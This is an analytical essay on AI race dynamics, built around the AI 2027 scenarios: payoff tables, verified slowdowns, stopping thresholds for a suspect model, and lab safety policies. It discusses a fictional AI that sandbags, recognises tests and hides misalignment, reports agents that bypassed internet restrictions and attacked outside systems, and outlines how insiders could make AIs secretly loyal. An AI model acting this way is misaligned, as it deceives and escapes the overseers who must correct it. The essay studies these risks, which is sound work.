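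Slightly different facts can turn one game into the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each country values winning the race at 10, a joint slowdown at 8, losing to its rival at 2, and a takeover by misaligned AI at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an average payoff of 6. Suppose also that the probability of a race ending in a takeover is p, whether one country races or both do. Every payoff except that of a joint slowdown is then multiplied by 1 − p.

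With p at 10%, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 8, 8 | 1.8, 9 |
| **United States races** | 9, 1.8 | 5.4, 5.4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China slows down, the United States gets 9 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 5.4 by racing and 1.8 by slowing down. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 5.4 each when they could have had 8 each.

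With p at 50%, it becomes an assurance game.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 8, 8 | 1, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China slows down, the United States now gets 8 by slowing down too and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gets it 3 rather than 1. A joint slowdown and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

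The game changes once p exceeds 20%, because 10(1 − p) then falls below 8. Fear of misaligned AI therefore makes agreement easier, but both sides have to feel it. Greater fear also reduces how much they have to trust each other. If p is 50%, a country should slow down when it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. If p is 30%, that threshold rises to about 74%.

Raising the value of winning has the opposite effect. If victory is worth 20, racing alone is worth 10 even with a 50% chance of takeover, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. So it matters what each government thinks it is competing for. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that China's policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services, and do not aim to build artificial general intelligence. If so, China places less value on winning a race to superintelligence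 than many Americans assume. But this could change, as it does in AI 2027, where the General Secretary distrusts software companies until hawks in his party persuade him to commit fully to AI in mid-2026.

Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even if the danger stays the same. If a country that cheats on a joint slowdown is caught in time with probability d, and its rival then resumes racing too, the payoffs in the first table give the cheat an expected 9(1 − d) + 5.4d, or 9 − 3.6d. This is less than the 8 it would get by complying whenever d is above about 28%. On these numbers, inspectors could miss most cheating and cheating would still be worse than complying. Detection has to come early, though, because catching a cheat that already has a decisive lead achieves little.

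In both tables, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, however much it fears a takeover, unless joining would make one much more likely. If China racing alone has a 50% chance of ending in a takeover, the United States gets a payoff of 1 by staying out. It should still join unless doing so would raise the chance above 83%. People who favour slowing down unilaterally therefore need to show that a second racer makes a takeover much more likely, or that losing to China is less bad than the tables assume.

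### Which game the endings depict

The tables treat the two countries as equals, but they aren't equals in November of the race ending. Suppose American leaders put the danger at 10% and their chance of winning a joint race at 90%. A joint race is then worth 9.2 × 0.9 = 8.28 to them, slightly more than the 8 they would get from a joint slowdown, so they prefer the race and face no dilemma. China, with a 10% chance of winning, gets only 2.52 from a joint race, which explains why it offers so much to stop.

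China's concessions could in principle solve this problem. A joint slowdown is worth 16 to the two countries together, so a deal that gave the United States 9 and China 7 would be better for both than racing. But China would have to keep its promises after a pause had let it catch up, and the President doesn't seem interested in the concessions on offer.

American leaders are also wrong about the danger. Agent-5 is misaligned and already controls much of what they see, so racing is worth close to nothing to either country. If both governments knew this, they would be in an extreme version of the assurance game. The General Secretary partly knows, because Chinese safety researchers have shown him evidence that frightens him. The Americans need to be convinced that their own AI is misaligned at least as much as they need to be convinced that China is honest. Evidence that both governments accepted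 might have helped convince them about their AI, but devices on Chinese chips would not have.

In the slowdown ending, the December talks come closer to a true assurance game. OpenBrain has caught Agent-4 deceiving it, DeepCent suspects its own model has the same faults, and both governments have engineers who think verification is feasible. The main thing the governments lack is confidence in each other. The tables leave out the embarrassment of giving in. If agreeing lowered a leader's standing at home by more than 3 points, he would do better by racing, even with the danger at 50%. By February, the United States is pulling ahead again, and its position looks more like the one in the race ending.

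### Whether to win, deter or negotiate

The US administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, treats American dominance in technology as a matter of national security. The Brookings Institution's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the administration's policy a year later as voluntary, focused on security, and aimed above all at getting people to adopt AI.

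In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a detailed case against a treaty. They argue that China knows it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. They also think governments can't count and cap AI as they do missiles, because it is a general-purpose capability.

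Their account of China's motives fits AI 2027 fairly well, since China asks for a treaty when it is losing. But a leader can want his country to catch up and also fear its AI, as the General Secretary does. The argument about counting is weaker than it looks. Governments would find it hard to count AI systems, but the verification proposals rely on counting chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make.

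Some advocates of a decisive lead want it for the sake of safety. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a lead of one or two years could use some of that time to make AI safe, but that a two-month lead would be too short. The main objection to seeking such a lead is that the rival can anticipate it and may act before it is established.

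Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop this objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they are reasons not to race. A government that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has good reason to attack first. A race also leaves less time to keep the AI under control. Winning would put overwhelming power in a few hands, which threatens the democracy that the race was meant to protect. They conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", also called an assurance game.

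Americans can test the argument on themselves by imagining the two countries' positions reversed. In the scenario in *Please don't win the AI race*, China is about to reach superintelligence and America can't catch up, so America's only remaining option seems to be an ultimatum demanding a moratorium. In AI 2027, where America leads, China considers war in December 2027 and is making vague nuclear threats by February 2028.

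Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if governments believe its premises. A government that expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, and thinks its engineers can probably control the AI, still faces the payoffs in the first table. Most governments probably hold something like this view, and they may hold it until it is too late to negotiate calmly.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a balance that depends less on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and bombing datacentres if necessary. Because states expect this, none has much to gain by trying. In the tables, the threat of sabotage reduces the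 payoff for racing alone, as inspections do.

The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for AI dominance only if a rival can recognise the bid and stop it in time. Missile launches are easy to recognise, but there is no such clear sign when a company gradually automates its research. In AI 2027, the leading country gets the most use out of sabotage. America's first cyberattacks, in February 2027, do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main datacentre from outside networks. A year later the attacks work much better because American AI has improved. China, the weaker country, has fewer good options and considers invading Taiwan. A threat that only the leader can carry out won't restrain the leader, and a mistaken attack could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

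### A verified slowdown

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now recommends a verified deal called Plan A, which it set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every other country could check what those companies were doing.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would buy time by preventing AIs from rapidly improving themselves. Companies would publish almost everything about their research ("everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look*). Access to AI would spread widely, so that other companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. Finally, progress would be reversible, because if the agreement broke down, the countries would destroy any datacentres built since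 it was made. Otherwise a failed treaty could leave the world worse off than no treaty, because the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

The case for a treaty over a unilateral pause depends largely on how long alignment takes. OpenBrain solves it in about three months, but Kokotajlo now says it will obviously take longer, probably more than a year. He isn't sure that ten years would be enough for human researchers alone. If he is right, no lead in AI 2027 is long enough to solve alignment during a unilateral pause.

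He also thinks that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on their owners, which nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. This gives a leading country a selfish reason to hold back that it mostly lacked with nuclear weapons. As a model of cooperation, he prefers the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials were in constant contact although neither side fully trusted the other and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. The comparison is imperfect because those two countries were already fighting the same enemy, while the United States and China would first have to agree that they have one.

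The plan's supporters think verification is affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report their estimates that about 99% of computing power for AI sits in large datacentres that governments could declare, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. The harder problem is that the leader would have to give up its lead, since one of Plan A's aims is to let other countries catch up. Dodge and Hochberg fear this outcome. According to Plan A, being ahead no longer leads to dominance if self-improvement is banned and research is open. That holds only as long as the ban does, so the leader would be giving up an existing advantage in return for a promise about the future.

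The people who wrote the plan put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He now favours a more gradual approach in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. If he is right, the payoff for slowing down alone is better than the tables suggest. His argument doesn't hold in the slowdown ending, where DeepCent catches up after OpenBrain slows down, but by then DeepCent has stolen Agent-2 and can use it for its own research.

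### The dialogue announced in September 2026

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their next exchange was due by November. In its own statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

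A channel for reporting incidents commits neither country to slow down and includes no inspections, but it could still change how the two governments see their rivalry. If each learned promptly about the other's accidents, both might come to believe that the danger is high, and American leaders would then share the General Secretary's fear in AI 2027. But each government would have to report its own failures honestly to a rival that might exploit them. Fudan University's analysis of Trump and Xi's talks in Beijing expected no immediate breakthrough and hoped for a shared understanding of "bottom lines" (what neither side will accept). Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quotes a more impatient view, that the United States will sooner or later need either an enforceable treaty or "sub-threshold warfare" (damaging China's AI industry without starting an open war).

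## How much evidence is enough to stop using an AI

Without an agreement, a company that suspects its own AI has to decide alone whether to stop using it. OpenBrain faces this decision in October 2027, when the evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but inconclusive. Competition from DeepCent affects how much proof OpenBrain's leaders want before they act, though it doesn't change how trustworthy Agent-4 is.

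### The evidence before the committee

OpenBrain's researchers have three warning signs about Agent-4. The noise test suggests that it is holding back on some alignment tasks. Red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) has turned up some troubling results. Probes that look for particular kinds of thought in its internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about those subjects when it does alignment research, but it sometimes seems to think about them during other work.

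The researchers also deliberately made some models misaligned. These models stayed misaligned through training, and OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect the misalignment. This weakens the evidence in Agent-4's favour, which consists largely of tests it has passed, though it isn't evidence against Agent-4 in particular. Agent-3 runs those tests, and they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well.

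The less worried researchers and executives answer that probes and red-teaming both raise false alarms. AI 2027 says that any one of the anomalies could be an ordinary quirk of a system that nobody fully understands, but that the pattern is troubling. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the committee starts with a 20% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and each of the three signs is twice as likely if it is. One sign raises the chance to 33%, and three independent signs raise it to 67%. But if all three have a common harmless cause, such as the amount of alignment research Agent-4 does, they count for little more than one. So the committee ought to ask whether a single harmless explanation could cover all three signs, because finding a separate explanation for each is much easier and proves much less.

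The less worried side argues that the evidence is inconclusive. That is a reason to continue only if the worried researchers have to prove their case, and nobody in the story argues that they should. In August, officials and OpenBrain had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres "where anything suspicious is detected". The September evidence easily met that standard. The officials set the low standard when they thought a rogue AI was unlikely and a shutdown was hypothetical. By October, a shutdown would mean losing their best researcher and perhaps their lead.

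The standard of evidence is also high in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after contradictions between its isolated copies expose what it was hiding. AI 2027 says in a note that this was enough evidence for OpenBrain's leaders and would be "far more than enough evidence for most people". The vote to slow down gave the researchers time to get better evidence, so it doesn't mean that the committee found the October evidence sufficient for a shutdown.

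In September, the safety team asks to pause Agent-4 until it can finish more tests, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. In October, the researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4, arguing that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI they can't trust. The chief executive, who is only pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise of extra training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. This gives the people who want to continue nearly everything they asked for.

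In the race ending, the compromise also weakens the evidence against Agent-4. The quick fixes (a change to the Spec and a little retraining) only hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 becomes more cautious. The worried researchers keep looking for ways to catch it, but they have less to show the committee than they had before the vote.

### Accepting that an AI is aligned

Agent-4's alignment depends on how it has internalised the Spec, but the people at OpenBrain deciding whether to accept it as aligned are also thinking about what they could lose. If DeepCent suddenly dropped out of the race, Agent-4's aims would stay the same, but the committee might vote differently on the same evidence.

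In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never completely verifies any hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

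The claim that Agent-4 is safe to use looks much more like the claim about the drug than the one about belt buckles. Yet the committee wants strong evidence of danger before it will stop, whereas Rudner's drug tester would want strong evidence of safety before continuing. The committee's standard makes sense only if stopping by mistake would be at least as bad as continuing by mistake. Some members may well believe that, because they think stopping would hand the future to China. Rudner's argument doesn't show that they are wrong, but it does imply that their decision rests on a value judgement as well as a judgement about Agent-4. He wanted scientists to make value judgements openly, because making them unconsciously leaves part of their method "scientifically out of control".

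Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. Suppose a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor who wants to give it to children needs to be surer that it is free of live virus than a vet who wants to give it to pet monkeys. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch, the verdict will be wrong for one of them, but both can use a probability.

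Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he acknowledged that Rudner's point was one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, which needed a satisfactory theory of probability.

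Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities would help OpenBrain. If the safety team reported a 30% chance that Agent-4 was misaligned, an inconclusive finding would no longer seem like a reason to carry on, because that chance might still be far too high. A probability would also let OpenBrain judge each use of Agent-4 separately, since a risk that is tolerable when Agent-4 writes code under supervision may be intolerable when it guards the company's network or designs its own successor.

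But Rudner is right that value judgments come in before the committee sees an estimate. Nobody has a track record with AIs like Agent-4, so honest researchers could put the chance that it is misaligned at 5% or 80%, and somebody has to choose which estimate to present. Somebody also has to decide how sensitive to make the probes. A more sensitive probe catches more lies but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets the sensitivity is deciding which mistake is worse. OpenBrain made such a choice when it ignored its early lie detectors.

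### A threshold for stopping

A simple calculation shows how a rival can change the decision without changing the evidence. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from AI 2027. Let

- p be the chance that the company's AI is misaligned,
- D be the loss if the company uses a misaligned AI anyway,
- K be the other costs of stopping, such as lost research and income,
- r be the added chance that the rival wins if the company stops, and
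- q be the chance that the rival's AI is misaligned.

Suppose that a victory for the rival's misaligned AI would also cost D. The expected loss from continuing is then pD, and the expected loss from stopping is K + rqD. Stopping is better when

p > K/D + rq.

If K/D is 0.1, r is 0.5 and q is 0.6, OpenBrain should stop using the AI when p, the chance of misalignment, is above 0.4. With no rival, r is 0 and the threshold falls to 0.1. A committee that put the chance of misalignment at 25% should therefore stop if OpenBrain had no rival, but continue if it had the rival in this example.

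The rival also makes the threshold less sensitive to the stakes. If D becomes ten times larger and K stays the same, the threshold without a rival falls from 0.1 to 0.01, as we would expect from Rudner's drug example. With the rival, it falls only from 0.4 to 0.31, because a disaster caused by the rival's AI would be ten times worse too. The argument that even a small risk of human extinction justifies stopping is therefore much weaker when stopping also risks extinction.

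Jeffrey discusses minimax, the very cautious rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under this rule, whether OpenBrain should stop depends on whether it has a rival. If it has no rival, it should stop as long as K is smaller than D. If it has one, it should continue, because the worst outcome of stopping is losing K and then also losing D to the rival's AI.

The figure of 0.4 is based on treating the two AIs as unrelated, but DeepCent has built on a stolen copy of Agent-2 and probably uses similar training. Evidence against Agent-4 is therefore also evidence against DeepCent's AI. If the two are equally likely to be misaligned, q equals p, and the condition becomes p > (K/D)/(1 − r). With the same values of K/D and r, the threshold falls to 0.2. OpenBrain's leaders seem to overlook this. They worry that a pause would give China control over the future, but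 that could happen only if China could control its AI.

Losing to an *aligned* Chinese AI might also seem very bad to the White House. If it would be half as bad as D, we have to add r(1 − q)/2, or 0.1, to the original threshold, which raises it from 0.4 to 0.5. The White House uses the same standard in the later scenario from the AI Futures Project, where it has Agent-4 shut down when it thinks misalignment is more likely than not.

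The committee also has an option between stopping and continuing, which is to have OpenBrain pause for two weeks and run more tests. Jeffrey points out that a skater who is unsure of the ice has no such option, because he can't arrange to fall in only part of the way. Suppose the pause adds an expected loss of 0.05D, including the loss from the small added chance that a misaligned rival wins. Suppose also that the tests detect a misaligned AI half the time and never flag an aligned one. If they flag Agent-4, OpenBrain stops, which adds a further loss of 0.4D. The expected losses, as a fraction of D, are as follows.

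| Chance that Agent-4 is misaligned | Continue | Test first | Stop now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On these numbers, testing is the best choice if the chance of misalignment is between about 17% and 50%. That range includes many of the estimates a reasonable person might make in October 2027, and it supports the safety team's September request better than its October one.

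It also shows that the chief executive's compromise is flawed because the committee is betting mainly on an untested fix. If extra training had an 80% chance of correcting a misaligned Agent-4, the expected loss at a 30% chance of misalignment would be only 0.06, better than anything in the table. If the training does nothing, the loss is 0.30, the same as continuing. If it teaches Agent-4 to hide its misalignment, so that later tests catch it one time in ten, testing is no longer the best choice, however likely misalignment seems.

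The calculation leaves out several things. DeepCent might slow down if OpenBrain did, or win even if OpenBrain continued. Somebody might catch a misaligned Agent-4 before it did much harm. Most of the people who would bear the loss D are not on the committee, and many are not American. Perhaps most importantly, the committee has to get its estimates from interested parties. The executives who estimate K and r want to continue, and Agent-4 does much of the research that bears on p.

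### Promises that depend on competitors

Real companies have taken competitors into account in their safety policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a promise in Anthropic's original 2023 policy. The company would pause development and deployment, whatever anyone else did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

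Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this promise. Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem, because if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

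An appendix lists three commitments related to competitors. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, they are roughly as follows.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay as needed until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk |
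| A competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Agent-4 would easily count as a "highly capable" model, which broadly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

The first two commitments fit the calculation above well. The product rq is small both when Anthropic is clearly ahead, because r is small, and when its competitors are careful, because q is small, so weaker evidence of danger is enough to justify stopping. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is OpenBrain's position in October 2027. Even its promise to delay when it is ahead lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

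The appendix also makes the burden of proof depend on what a company knows about its competitors. A company with a clear lead must make a strong argument that its AI is safe. If it can't tell how far ahead it is, or how careful its rivals are, it doesn't have to make that argument before continuing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

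Anthropic says in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. This freedom matters, but OpenBrain's committee had it too. A promise is meant to settle the matter before the pressure arrives, and Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise before the situation it feared had come about.

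In the company's defence, pausing alone could make the world less safe, and a promise isn't worth much if nobody expects the company to keep it. But every developer can think of itself as the responsible one, as OpenBrain's leaders do. If each company estimates q for its rivals and judges its own p generously, they can all conclude that their rivals are the reason to continue.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. At the "highly capable" level, a developer should make a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The case should also allow for the possibility that AIs have manipulated much of the evidence. Under that standard, inconclusive evidence would count against Agent-4.

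The competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would revise its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

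OpenAI's clause makes most sense for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model without safeguards, a safeguarded model from OpenAI adds little to the danger. The reasoning is less convincing for misalignment, because a misaligned AI at OpenBrain adds to the risk that humans lose control even if DeepCent already has one.

### Pauses in 2026 without a rival's agreement

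People who build these systems often say that no company can safely slow down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Another signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios. In September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

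Yet several companies held back that summer without waiting for their rivals. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This reverses the burden of proof in OpenBrain's committee, since OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that the danger was absent. But the danger was a capability, which testers can measure much more directly than hidden aims.

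OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations after its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

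OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access on September 20 and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

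This pause is the closest of the 2026 cases to what OpenBrain's safety team asked for, because it covered the use of the models as well as their training. It counts against the idea that a company with close rivals will never stop unless its rivals do too, because OpenAI had several strong competitors and no assurance that any of them would wait.

The evidence was very different, though, because OpenAI knew what its agent had done, while OpenBrain's committee has to act on signs that might all be false alarms, about an AI that takes care not to cause an incident. Carrying on after the Hugging Face attack would also have damaged OpenAI's reputation, whatever its leaders thought about misalignment, so part of K may have been negative. Most of the summer's pauses lasted weeks, which keeps r small. They resemble the two-week test in the table more than an open-ended search for a new way to align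 an AI.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision delayed its products without taking it out of the race. Withholding a release is also easier than the choice in AI 2027, which is whether to stop using an AI internally.

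We can't infer from these cases how often companies stop, because we hear mainly about the ones that do. A company that saw ambiguous warning signs, applied a quick fix and carried on would have no reason to announce it. In AI 2027, the public learns of the evidence against Agent-4 only through a leak.

In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over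 safety concerns. Later that month, Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Anthropic could promise the first step alone because using outside evaluators would reduce a company's lead only a little, whereas slowing down might reduce it a lot. The promise is still relevant to the vote in the scenario. Before the slowdown, almost everyone judging Agent-4 either works for OpenBrain or depends on its success, and the company's leaders want far more evidence than most people would. Outside evaluators could tell the committee how the same evidence looks to someone with no stake in the race, but they could not stop Agent-4 unless the company or a government gave them the power to do so.

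## Whose goals the aligned AI serves

An aligned AI still has to take its goals from someone. In the slowdown ending, control of OpenBrain's AIs shifts to a different group within a few weeks, largely because of competition with China. In October 2027, the Spec is vague about who commands the AIs but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. By the end of November, a committee of executives and officials is in command and has amended the Spec to match.

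### From a company to a committee

Slowing down shrinks OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, and the President wants the other American companies' computing power to protect the remaining lead. He uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the next five companies' AI projects. Their leaders join the combined project, and the Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

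The White House set up the committee in October partly because it feared that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful and that the company's aims might diverge from the country's. But without DeepCent to outrun, the President would have had little reason to seek the support of five more companies. Competition therefore helps determine who sits on the committee, and so what an obedient AI will do.

Some members of the new leadership fantasise about taking over the world, and AI 2027 describes how they could try. A few executives and security staff could make the AIs secretly loyal to their group while the AIs still appeared to serve everyone else. The chief executive might not need a conspiracy. If the Spec told AIs to follow his orders, he could order them to make the next generation secretly obedient to him, which would probably be legal. An AI perfectly aligned with such a Spec would help him.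 He would also be taking a risk, because he would have to trust the AI with the attempt and could hardly ask many people to check its work.

A note in AI 2027 imagines how an executive and the President would each justify acting first. The executive thinks he must act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to himself, and the President thinks he must act before an unelected executive gains more power. Each plans to work out the details later. OpenBrain argues for racing DeepCent in the same way, excusing a dangerous step by pointing to what somebody worse would do first.

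Unlike the two countries, the committee's members can inspect one another. They agree that the full committee must approve any change to the Spec, and that AIs shouldn't help anyone change the goals of future AIs without approval. Orders the committee has formally approved outrank those of any single project leader, which outrank those of anyone else in the project. Every member can read the logs of all conversations with the AIs, except those of ordinary consumers, who can't use the most powerful models. An AI that reasons in readable English would also struggle to hide a secret loyalty, but this protection weakens when OpenBrain moves to Safer-3, whose reasoning only another AI can follow.

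These rules protect the members from one another much better than they protect anyone else. If sign-off from the full committee means everyone must agree, any member can veto a secret takeover, but also an amendment that would put Congress above the committee.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two meanings of alignment. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever this does to others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. The system works but also makes politics more polarised, and Mark leaves it running. It is directly aligned with him but socially misaligned.

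Most definitions of alignment don't specify whether they mean direct or social alignment. Paul Christiano's "intent alignment" is a form of direct alignment, since it requires only that an AI try to do what its operator wants. As Korinek and Balwit point out, the operator might want something that harms other people. In May 2028, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. The model does what its operator wants, but most of its users would presumably object if they knew.

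Social alignment is harder to define because people disagree. Korinek and Balwit count only the choices on which a society broadly agrees. An AI is socially aligned if it never contradicts that agreement, and the standard doesn't constrain it where people disagree. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so the standard becomes less demanding as the group grows. The 2022 essay *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* concludes more pessimistically that AI can hardly be aligned with humans in general when humans aren't aligned with each other.

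Competition between companies fits this account quite well. A company's AI that takes customers from another company harms the loser, but it can still be socially aligned because society permits companies to compete within the law. Countries have no comparable society above them that has agreed on such limits. Korinek and Balwit therefore say that alignment at the level of a country may not be enough, and they look for things nearly all of humanity agrees on, such as taking basic precautions against extinction.

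We can also ask what it means for an AI to serve someone. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several possible targets for alignment, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists as instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. People in OpenBrain's position could easily overlook these differences, because an AI that does what the President says usually also does what he means. But when he makes a questionable decision, what the AI should do depends on which target it follows.

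### "We win, they lose"

In February 2028, the President asks Safer-3 how to proceed. It says he can hold back, race to crush China or make a deal, and warns that a race might provoke a nuclear war. According to a note in AI 2027, a deal could also slow the disruption to society and direct AI towards peaceful uses. Safer-3 still has some doubt about whether humans can keep control of its successors, and thinks it could reduce the risk of losing control if it had room to be cautious. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses the race. AI 2027 calls this the "We win, they lose" strategy, a phrase from the investor Marc Andreessen.

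Whether Safer-3 is aligned with the President depends on which of Gabriel's targets it follows.

| What Safer-3 follows | What it would do after he chooses to race |
|---|---|
| His instructions | Help him race |
| His intentions | Help him race, but stop short of a nuclear war he doesn't want |
| His revealed preferences | Help him race, since his choice suggests that he prefers it |
| His informed preferences | Work out what he would choose if he fully understood the risk of losing control |
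| His interests | Favour whatever would leave him best off, quite possibly the deal |
| Moral values | Give weight to the Chinese citizens who would suffer |

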